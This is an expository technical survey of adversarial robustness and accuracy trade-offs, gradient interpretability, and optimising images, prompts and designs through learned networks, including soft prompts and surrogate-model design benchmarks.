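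The dimpled-manifold model and the feature view differ on how adversarial training affects accuracy. Under the dimpled-manifold model, a sufficiently flexible network could deepen its dimples without becoming less accurate, but the feature view holds that a robust network gives up information that no amount of flexibility would restore.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that some data make the loss of accuracy unavoidable. In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label. With p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all the weak features identifies the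 label more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or about 0.11, can shift the mean of each weak feature to its value for the opposite label. This reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

No classifier can escape this. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features are centred on the negative side. Without an attack, 5% of negative inputs fit this description. Under attack, 95% of positive inputs do. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so whatever share it gets right in one group it gets wrong in the other, and the attacked group is 19 times as large. In general, a classifier with error rate e on unaltered inputs has

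robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p)

When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures. More training data would not help, because even the best possible classifier for unaltered inputs is fragile.

The theorem shows only that such data can exist. People seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs are not data of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues argue that a network may still depend on fragile features even where a better solution exists, and would then lose accuracy when robust training removes those features.

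"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" found a trade-off between the two in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially on MNIST. With the full training sets it lowered accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further. This is consistent with both the non-robust-features view and the dimpled-manifold model. On the first view, extra images help an ordinary network learn weak patterns that a robust one can't use, while on the second they give a robust network more points to bend its boundary around.

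Tsipras and colleagues separated the explanations better with a simpler test, in which they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the trade-off here can't come from the difficulty of making deep dimples.

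### Robust accuracy in 2026

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, the public ranking, with ordinary networks. In comparisons with ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture, networks trained against L-infinity limits were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The average loss was 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against the weaker L2 limit of 0.5, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Only two networks beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each, and one of those counterparts had a similar architecture rather than the same one. The baselines come from published results with varying training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

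Recent work on defences also describes a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) treats it as an open problem. One established method in its comparison gives an 18-layer network 81.1% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 50.1% under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss of ordinary accuracy and describes this as common in adversarial training.

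The most robust networks in Bunzel's comparison do considerably better:

| | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best robust accuracy | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Same network, unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Best ordinary network, unaltered images | 99.5% | 91.0% |

An attack lowers the accuracy of the best robust networks by 17 or 18 points, and even without an attack they are 6 to 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary networks. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The accuracies under attack are only upper bounds.

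Larger networks may not close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best network reached 74%, and they predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. The forecast is for accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show whether a larger robust network could match an ordinary one on unaltered images.

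### Gradients that people can interpret

Tsipras and colleagues also looked at what robust networks respond to. They coloured each pixel by its entry in the input gradient of the loss. The resulting images looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that people notice. Researchers now call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned.

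Adversarial training also changes what adversarial perturbations look like. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with L2 limits larger than those used in training, by a factor of about 3 on MNIST, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. The images that fooled ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those that fooled adversarially trained networks often looked like members of another class.

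On the feature view, the attacker has to change ears or wheels because the robust network no longer relies on patterns that a faint change can reverse. Shamir and colleagues explain the same pictures by arguing that deeper dimples move the boundary further away perpendicular to the manifold but barely change its distance along the manifold, so the gradient has a larger component along the manifold. They add that a somewhat longer step straight off the manifold would still fool the network.

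The link between gradients and robustness extends to recent models. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored 38 systems, including vision-language models, by how well the edges in the input gradient matched the edges in the image. Computed from only a few unrelated photographs, the score ranked pairs of systems correctly by robustness 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries made the ranking much less accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no general theory yet explains the connection.

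A network whose gradients follow edges doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made to produce disagreement between it and another classifier.

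That figure is less damning than it looks, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way choice, exactly one matches the person and the average has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Other differences also remain after adversarial training. The perceptual manifolds of robust networks have fewer dimensions than those of ordinary networks, but still far more than sets of photographs.

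### Which slopes become flatter

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that uses the manifold directly. Let u be random noise and u_off its off-manifold part. They call a model f off-manifold robust, to degree ρ, if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

For very small noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, the output changes by g·u, where g is the gradient of f. The denominator is then σ²‖g‖² and the numerator is σ²‖g_off‖². The fraction becomes

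‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² = 1 − 1/R²

where R is the norm ratio of the gradient. A small ρ therefore forces the gradient to lie close to the manifold, and the reverse also holds. This is their first theorem. It shows that the two properties are the same thing measured in two ways, so the work of explanation falls on why robust training should produce either.

There are two arguments that regularisation can reduce a network's sensitivity to input changes perpendicular to the data manifold. The first concerns gradient-norm regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the loss. By Pythagoras, this penalty splits into λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖², where g_on and g_off are the parts of the gradient along and perpendicular to the manifold. Fitting the labels requires some slope along the manifold, so reducing g_on conflicts with accuracy. The network's answers on the data do not depend on g_off, so training can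 reduce that part without losing accuracy. The second argument is that weight decay keeps the weights of a linear model within the span of the data, which makes the model completely insensitive to changes perpendicular to that span.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove a result about the best possible classifier, which uses the exact probability of every image within each class. Its gradient for a class is the direction that makes the image more typical of that class, minus the average of such directions over all classes. Anything unrelated to the class, such as an uninformative background, cancels out. What remains lies on what they call the signal manifold, and they suggest that gradients look meaningful to people when they lie there. But the best classifier for the data with the fragile coordinate x₂ is x₁ + 40x₂, whose gradient points almost entirely along x₂. That gradient carries information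 about the class but a person could not interpret it, so the suggestion holds only if people can also see the informative patterns.

The main test used 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing (training on images with random noise added) or adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder with a 128-number code provided estimates of the tangent directions. The test measured how much the output probabilities changed under random perturbations of the same length along and away from the surface. It also measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable.

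All three methods produced the same sequence:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, starting above the on-manifold level | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below the on-manifold level | Roughly constant | High | Closest to the diffusion model's |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Less natural again |

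Robust networks trained on ImageNet also had more natural gradients. Srinivas and colleagues pushed robustness further on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and both accuracy and gradient quality eventually declined. They also placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training greatly increased the difference.

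At the starting point on CIFAR-10, if a random normal direction is steeper than a random tangent one, R must be above its chance level, which is 4.9 for this code size. Shamir and colleagues measured 5.59, so the two studies agree, provided the perturbations were small enough for the gradient to predict their effect. In the middle regime, most of the gradient is still off the manifold because there are 23 times as many normal directions as tangent ones. When the two sensitivities are equal, 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. That share falls to half only when the average tangent direction is 4.8 times as steep as the average normal one.

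### The same boundary or a different one

The change in slopes fits the deeper-dimples account closely. Shamir and colleagues expected the off-manifold distance to the boundary to grow while the on-manifold distance stayed about the same, and expected training on random noise to have a similar effect. Srinivas and colleagues found that off-manifold sensitivity fell first under all three methods. However, they measured sensitivity rather than distance, and distance also depends on the margin.

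The same curves are hard to reconcile with Shamir and colleagues' explanation of the trade-off. If deeper dimples made accuracy harder to achieve, accuracy should have suffered while the normal slope was falling, but the steep loss came later, when the tangent slope fell too. This timing also limits the feature view, because fragile patterns that the autoencoder missed would count as off-manifold, and ignoring them should have reduced accuracy at the earlier stage. Srinivas and colleagues say only that networks in the middle regime are accurate, so these networks may still have lost a few points, like the 4.0 that Bunzel found for the weaker L2 attack.

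On balance, the evidence about accuracy favours the feature view. The linear digit classifiers lost accuracy even though they had no dimples to deepen. Ilyas and colleagues got robustness from ordinary training on images altered to keep only a robust network's features, which also supports this view. Of the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared under the L-infinity limit, the most accurate on unaltered images (95.2%) combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The ordinary classifier may be using information that the robust one does not use, although an ordinary classifier that simply fits the data better would have the same effect.

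## Optimising images and prompts through a network

People also change a network's input for purposes other than fooling it, such as finding an image that excites a particular neuron, a picture that matches a caption, or a prompt that makes a language model better at a task. They hold the trained network fixed and repeatedly move the input along the gradient of some output. This method, input optimisation, uses the same gradient as PGD but usually has no distance limit, so the search can go much further from real data than an attack does.

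### A step that raises only the learned score

Suppose that real inputs lie on a line, with position x, and that the input space has 1,000 further directions perpendicular to the line. The learned score rises by 1 per unit along the line and by 0.1 per unit in each perpendicular direction. The true score falls with the squared distance from the line:

learned score = x + 0.1(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀)

true score = x − (z₁² + … + z₁₀₀₀²)

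The two scores agree on every real input, where all the z values are zero. The gradient of the learned score has a tangent part of length 1 and a normal part of length 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2, so its total length is √11 = 3.3. A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the learned score by 3.3. It moves the input 0.30 along the line and 0.95 away from it, so the true score changes by 0.30 − 0.91 = −0.6. A step of the same length along the line would raise both scores by 1.

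The normal directions dominate here because there are so many of them, not because any single normal slope is steep. The gradient has a norm ratio of 3.3, compared with the 31.6 expected of a random direction, so it points along the data much more than chance would suggest. Input optimisation can therefore go wrong even without the unusually steep normal slopes that, according to the dimpled-manifold model, training produces.

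A very short step would still raise the true score. After a step of length t, the true score has changed by 0.30t − 0.91t², which is positive up to t = 0.33 and never exceeds 0.025. The learned score keeps rising at a constant rate, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. After a step of length 10, the learned score has risen by 33 and the true score has fallen by 88.

### Why plain ascent on images produces noise

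Feature visualisation optimises an input image to find out what a neuron in an image network responds to. The search starts from random noise and changes the image to raise the neuron's activity. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), searching without added constraints produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. A long search also brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the patterns dominate.

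Part of the reason is that most possible patterns contain fine detail. Only 1 in 64 of the directions in a 224-by-224 colour image keep each 8-by-8 block of pixels uniform, and all the others involve finer detail. The network's design also contributes. Many layers move across the image in steps of two or more pixels, so some pixels influence the output through more routes than their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important cause but not a full explanation.

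Optimising an image to raise a class's score gave better pictures than optimising it to raise the class's probability. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a search can make "cat" more probable just by lowering the other scores.

Salvatore and colleagues optimised noise images that, by CLIP's measure, matched their captions better than ordinary photographs do.

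### Smoothing, random shifts and generators

The most direct remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image after every step. In the worked example, a penalty equal to the squared distance from the line, which is exactly what the true score subtracts, is too weak. The search still ends at z = 0.05 in every normal direction because the learned score rises with each of those small moves, and together they lower the true score by 2.5. A penalty five times as strong reduces this loss to 0.1. For images, nobody knows the normal directions, so the penalty targets fine detail instead, and a strong one also removes real edges. Filters that preserve edges help slightly.

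Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the optimisation raises the average score over many versions. Shifting a pixel-level checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so the pattern largely cancels in that average, while a broad shape hardly changes. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail. Random transformations can't remove a misleading texture that activates the network wherever it appears.

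A stronger constraint is to search over the code of a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic image, instead of over the pixels. If each column of a matrix J gives the rate at which the image changes with one number in the code, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The columns are tangent to the surface of images that the generator can produce, so the part of g perpendicular to that surface contributes nothing. In the worked example, only the slope of 1 along the line would remain.

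This approach gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. The search can still be unstable. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, recall that people who used CLIP to steer image generators soon found that random transformations helped stabilise the search.

A clean picture can also mislead, because it shows only one extreme input. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Optimising several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them, produced some without eyes. The images all had the texture of fur, and one photograph that excited the neuron showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

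### Ascent on adversarially trained classifiers

One can also flatten the network's normal slopes instead of restricting the search. If each normal slope in the worked example falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a unit step along the gradient raises the learned score by 1.05 and the true score by 0.86. Srinivas and colleagues argue that adversarial training has a similar effect on image classifiers, making their gradients lie closer to the data manifold.

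In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this property to generate images. They trained a standard 50-layer classifier adversarially. To make an image of a class, they drew a starting point from a bell-curve distribution fitted to that class's photographs, then used PGD to move it towards the class while staying within a fixed L2 distance of that starting point. They used the same kind of search to fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images and turn horses into zebras.

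Santurkar and colleagues' images did better on the Inception Score than on the Fréchet Inception Distance. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure the robust classifier's images scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over between networks and make the scoring classifier overconfident. A high score from one network is therefore weak evidence of the quality of images optimised through another.

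The method also uses a less accurate classifier. The one behind the ImageNet pictures was right only 45% of the time, while an ordinary network of the same design reaches about 76%. Ascent can add only what the classifier has learned. Some of the classifiers for horses and zebras relied on the background instead of the animal and did not give meaningful translations.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses gradients from a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model.

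### Optimising many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker produced recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP networks, without a generator or adversarial training. They write the image as a sum of components P_r, each r pixels on a side and enlarged to full size:

image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(P_r) ), with r from 1 to 224

The tanh keeps the pixel values within the valid range. The search takes 100 gradient steps towards a caption, changing all the components at once. It averages the gradient over three CLIP networks and 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise. Fort and Whitaker show that plain gradient ascent on the pixels gave noise, that the transformations and several networks added some structure, and that the components made the picture coherent.

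The components work by changing the size of the search's steps. A uniform change of colour can appear in every component, and each pixel of a coarse component adds up the gradients of all the image pixels it covers. The finest checkerboard can appear only in the last component. By a rough calculation, the search moves a uniform colour about 80,000 times as far as the finest checkerboard when their slopes are the same size. Between these extremes, the step size falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Changing step sizes like this is called preconditioning, and as *Feature Visualization* points out, it changes the route of a search but not the location of the best images.

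This calculation weakens one of Fort and Whitaker's arguments. The power spectrum of their images falls as 1/f², as in natural photographs, which they take as a sign that the method leads towards natural images. But if the gradient is equally strong at every frequency, steps that shrink as 1/f produce a change whose power falls as 1/f². The spectrum may therefore come from the components rather than CLIP.

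The pictures are still good evidence that ordinary networks contain usable information about images. A generator might supply the shape of a volcano itself, but a sum of smooth components cannot, so the shape must come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker also recovered the main elements and style of pictures from their CLIP codes, which compress 150,528 values into 512. An ordinary network's gradient evidently has a meaningful coarse part, which plain gradient ascent hides under fine noise.

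Preconditioning leads to better images but leaves the score as unreliable as before, so the better images don't show that CLIP can tell a good picture from a bad one. In the worked example, slowing the search tenfold in every normal direction gives the same unit step as flattening the slopes to 0.01, with the same true gain of 0.86. But the learned score rises by 1.91 instead of 1.05, because slowing the search doesn't change the network.

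Some misleading solutions contain written words rather than noise. CLIP's score rises when the words of the caption appear in the picture, so Fort and Whitaker gave a negative weight to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the search from writing them. They also found that some CLIP networks produced poor pictures for no obvious reason, and they have no complete theory of why the components prevent noise. Their evidence is mainly sample pictures. So the knowledge is in the network, but the person who designs the search has to supply the preference for natural-looking images.

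### Prompts that fall between words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector called its embedding. At each position, real text can produce only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so real inputs are separate points with no surface between them for a search to follow. A gradient search over embeddings almost always ends at a list of vectors that no text produces, called a continuous or soft prompt.

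Soft prompts adapt a model to a task without changing its weights, but people cannot read them. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector in a soft prompt with the nearest token produces gibberish and eliminates the performance gain. It suggests that the model's behaviour between tokens may be very irregular, because the model is never trained on inputs there.

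In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the tokens nearest to a trained soft prompt can also form a readable text unrelated to the task. They used GPT-2 with 774 million weights, five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. For each pair of task and text, they started the soft prompt at the text and trained it on the task, with a penalty for moving away from the text.

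| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted soft prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt near unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Question types | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news stories with 89% accuracy but read as an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. Another graded film reviews but read as a line of computer code. Starting from a correct description of the task gave no advantage, as the average loss of accuracy was still about 1.5%. The effect was stronger in larger models, with the loss on the first task falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short texts were harder to match, and at four tokens the overlap fell below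 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues explain that every token is the nearest token to infinitely many vectors, and that a deep network can respond to those vectors in very different ways. This resembles the sensitivity behind adversarial examples, but the experiment doesn't show how small a displacement can change the response. "Nearest" here means having the largest dot product, and a vector can meet that condition without lying close to the token. Because the search started at the unrelated text, the results also show only that such prompts exist, not that ordinary prompt tuning finds them.

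The results of Khashabi and colleagues undermine a common way of checking soft prompts, because they show that the tokens nearest to a prompt's vectors cannot establish its meaning. *EmbedGrad* (2025) relies on this check. It fine-tunes the embeddings of a written prompt, finds that each original token remains the clear nearest neighbour of its adjusted vector, and concludes that the prompt has kept its meaning.

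Other soft prompts are far from every token. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) examined vectors that an adapter network produces from recorded speech for a language model to read. The median cosine similarity between a speech vector and its nearest token was only 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a real token and its nearest neighbour. The speech figures are hardly more than chance, since in 1,536 dimensions, as in one model studied, a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.11 with the nearest of 150,000 randomly placed tokens. The language model can still use the speech vectors, so a vector doesn't have to be close to a real token to carry meaning for the model.

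A model trained to translate soft prompts into text can recover some of what they contain. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, created 5,500 small classification tasks, each with five related labels, and learned a soft prompt for each task. They then trained a copy of the same language model to read a soft prompt and write out the labels. On new tasks, it recovered 80% of the labels. An earlier method, which has the original model describe the soft prompt, recovered none. They also trained a translator for more varied tasks. Its translations, used as ordinary prompts, kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

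As with image generators, part of the result comes from the translator. For example, when a task involved five musical instruments, the translator listed all five and added harp, cello and banjo.

### Readable prompts that excite a chosen neuron

A search that must return text can move only from token to token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, looked for short texts that strongly excite a chosen neuron or make a chosen next word likely. They maximised

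activation − λ × average surprise per token

where surprise measures how unlikely a language model finds each token given the ones before it. The search keeps eight prompts, each with a different λ. In every round it uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement tokens, tries 32 single-token changes to each prompt, and keeps the best result for each λ.

Prompts that produce higher activations tend to have higher perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise. A 12-token piece of the model's training text typically has a perplexity of about 40. In one test, the goal was to find a prompt that made the model predict "dog" as the next word without containing that word. The best prompt with a perplexity below 100 gave "dog" a lead of 1.1 in score over its closest rival. A lead of 3.2 required a perplexity of 208, and the largest lead, 4.6, came from gibberish with a perplexity of nearly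 19,000.

The search also revealed responses that ordinary text would rarely show. One neuron responds to phrases such as "for example", but also to the misspelling "exmaple", and unnatural combinations of "i.e." and "for example" excite it more than either phrase alone. But the results depended heavily on the starting text. In 60 runs from random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and at activations below about 5 the neuron also responds to many unrelated prompts.

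Gradients are a poor guide to replacing tokens in a prompt because each replacement changes the embedding a lot. If a token's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 with its nearest neighbour, and the two vectors are equally long, even the shortest replacement moves the embedding by about 90% of its length. A first-order estimate that works for the tiny changes in an image attack can easily fail over that distance.

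In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) therefore rely less on the gradient. They search for prompts that activate features found by sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The search first builds several groups of prompts from words to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between replacements guided by the gradient and replacements drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps the best prompts in each group so that it does not settle too early on variations of a single text. Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently outperformed earlier methods across layers and types of feature.

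*ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test for methods of this kind. As Cardoso and colleagues describe, it also introduces two changes to the method of Thompson and colleagues. The first uses a large language model to generate new variations of the current prompts. The second keeps the most activating tokens and uses another model to rewrite the words around them. Both should make the text more natural, but, as with image generators, they raise doubt about where the content comes from.

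### Tangent and normal gradients inside language models

The worked example treats the normal part of the gradient as pure error, and the remedies for images are mostly designed to remove it. Mackey and colleagues tested whether the normal part carries information, using a language model's activations (the vectors it computes at each layer) instead of its inputs.

Under a common hypothesis, each activation is a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights. Strengthening a concept then moves the activation along that concept's own vector, so the activation lies within its own tangent space. On a circle around the origin, by contrast, a point's position vector is perpendicular to the tangent there. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the concepts that combine linearly and remove those the model stores in curved form.

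An experiment on a small network confirmed this. The network added numbers modulo 53 using circular representations and copied a short list of values using linear ones. When Mackey and colleagues kept only the tangent part of its activations, it still copied almost perfectly but added no better than chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved addition and ruined copying.

Mackey and colleagues then tested a tool called the J-lens on three language models with 3 to 7 billion weights. The J-lens averages, over many texts, the gradient of the model's final activations with respect to earlier ones, and uses the average to list the words an activation is leading towards. The 371 test items check, for example, whether the unstated middle step of a two-step question appears on that list. Mackey and colleagues expected the tangent part of the averaged gradient to account for most of the tool's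 success, but the normal part did better. They also reported results with the exact gradient at each activation. The table shows how often the right word was among the top ten.

| | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient, full | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Averaged gradient, tangent part | 27% | 19% | 37% |
| Averaged gradient, normal part | 35% | 47% | 57% |
| Exact gradient, full | 41% | 39% | 48% |
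| Exact gradient, tangent part | 39% | 35% | 48% |
| Exact gradient, normal part | 9% | 10% | 20% |

(The averaged and exact results weight the groups of test items slightly differently.)

The normal component of the averaged gradient is clearly not just noise. Mackey and colleagues suggest that training favours simple functions, and that this preference also shapes the model's behaviour away from its usual activations, even though the outputs on real data do not determine that behaviour.

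With the exact gradient, however, nearly all of the effect comes from the tangent part. According to Mackey and colleagues, the averaged tangent part is weak because tangent spaces differ from one activation to the next, so the tangent parts of the gradients partly cancel when averaged, especially in late layers. A direction that is normal at one activation can also be tangent at another, which may explain why the averaged normal part holds so much information.

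In layer 20 of these models, the tangent directions made up 4% to 11% of all directions and accounted for 5% to 26% of the squared gradient, so they were on average somewhat steeper than directions overall. Shamir and colleagues found the same for input gradients on MNIST and ImageNet.

Input optimisation follows the exact gradient at one input, so the lower half of the table is the closer comparison. If input gradients behave like those in the table, restricting the search to tangent directions would lose little information. Those directions are harder to find for text, because real text inputs are separate points.

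## Designs, plans and rewards scored by a learned model

Engineers also use input optimisation to make decisions. They search for a molecule or machine part that a network scores highly, or for a series of robot movements that it predicts will succeed. Developers train chatbots to give answers that a network predicts people will like. People then act on the results, so an overrated input wastes an experiment or does harm. They can also measure the true value afterwards and see how far the learned score differs from it.

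### Designing with a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a network that predicts a quantity too costly to measure often, such as how brightly a protein glows. In offline optimisation, engineers train a surrogate on a fixed set of past designs and their measured values, then change a design by gradient ascent to raise its predicted value, without taking new measurements.

In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) collected eight problems of this kind. The simplest method they tested takes 200 ascent steps from each of the 128 best past designs. A simulator, a set of measurements or a separate reference model then scores the 128 results, and the best score is taken as the method's result. The table gives averages over eight runs for six of the problems, on a scale where higher is better. The last two columns give results for remedies.

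| Problem | Best past design | Plain ascent | Ascent on the lowest of five predictions | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Drug molecule | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Body of the "Ant" robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Body of the "D'Kitty" robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.06 |

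On the Ant problem, plain ascent started from a set of designs that included one scoring 0.57, but the best of its 128 results scored 0.29. It did very well on the DNA problem, where the training set held about half of all possible sequences, so the search could hardly get far from the data. The superconductor scores are less reliable because the reference model for that problem is also learned and may be wrong about unusual designs too.

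Counting only the best of 128 results also makes every method look better than it is, since someone would have to build and test all 128 to find it. Plain ascent's median result for the hopping robot scored 0.09.

### Lowering the score where ascent leads

The conservative model in the last column comes from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They change how the surrogate learns, and leave the search as plain gradient ascent. Each training step has three parts:

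1. Take a past design x₀ with measured value y.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate f, from x₀ to a new design x_T.
3. Adjust the weights to bring f(x₀) closer to y, to lower f(x_T) and to raise f(x₀).

In symbols, training minimises

½ E[(f(x₀) − y)²] + α ( E[f(x_T)] − E[f(x₀)] )

The method resembles adversarial training, where the correct label is known because an adversarially perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat. Here, the method has to assume that the surrogate overestimates the true score of x_T, because nobody has measured it.

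If the surrogate is nearly linear along the ascent, with gradient g and step size η, 50 steps move the design by 50ηg and raise the score by 50η‖g‖². The extra term is therefore roughly a penalty on the squared gradient, like the one Srinivas and colleagues used on image classifiers. This penalty mainly flattens slopes that aren't needed to fit the past designs.

Trabucco and colleagues adjust α during training so that the average rise stays below a fixed limit. For robot bodies and other continuous designs, the limit is half a standard deviation of the measured values. With their step size and the 60 numbers that describe an Ant body, the linear estimate gives a gradient of at most 0.16. The whole search then moves each number by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the method also restricts how much the search can change a design.

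They prove that if α is large enough and the search takes no more steps than the ascents in training, the surrogate doesn't on average overrate the designs the search finds, though it may overrate individual ones. In their experiments, the designs' true value stayed high even when the search ran longer, whereas with an ordinary surrogate it peaked and then fell.

The median results were lower, at 0.52 for the Ant body and 0.38 for the hopping controller, each below the score of the best past design. A laboratory that could run only one test would often do better to keep its best existing design.

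### Design methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat misleading surrogates as the central difficulty. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that search through a surrogate from methods that model the promising designs directly. *ROOT* (2025), a method of the second type, learns to turn low-value designs into high-value ones. Because data is scarce, it generates more from artificial functions that resemble the real one.

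Some research on surrogates now aims for accurate slopes rather than accurate values. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) cites a proof that bounds how badly a search can do, based on the gap between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. The basic reason is that if the two gradients differ by at most ε along a path of length ℓ, the surrogate's error grows by at most εℓ. Good predictions on past designs don't make ε small, because values on the data don't determine the slopes in directions normal to the data. That paper matches the surrogate's gradients to those of several related functions to preserve the structure those functions share. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) approaches the problem through ranking, since a search only has to identify the better of two designs.

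Ordinary surrogates also don't indicate when their predictions are unreliable. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for surrogates that output a range of likely values, so that the search can lower the scores of uncertain designs.

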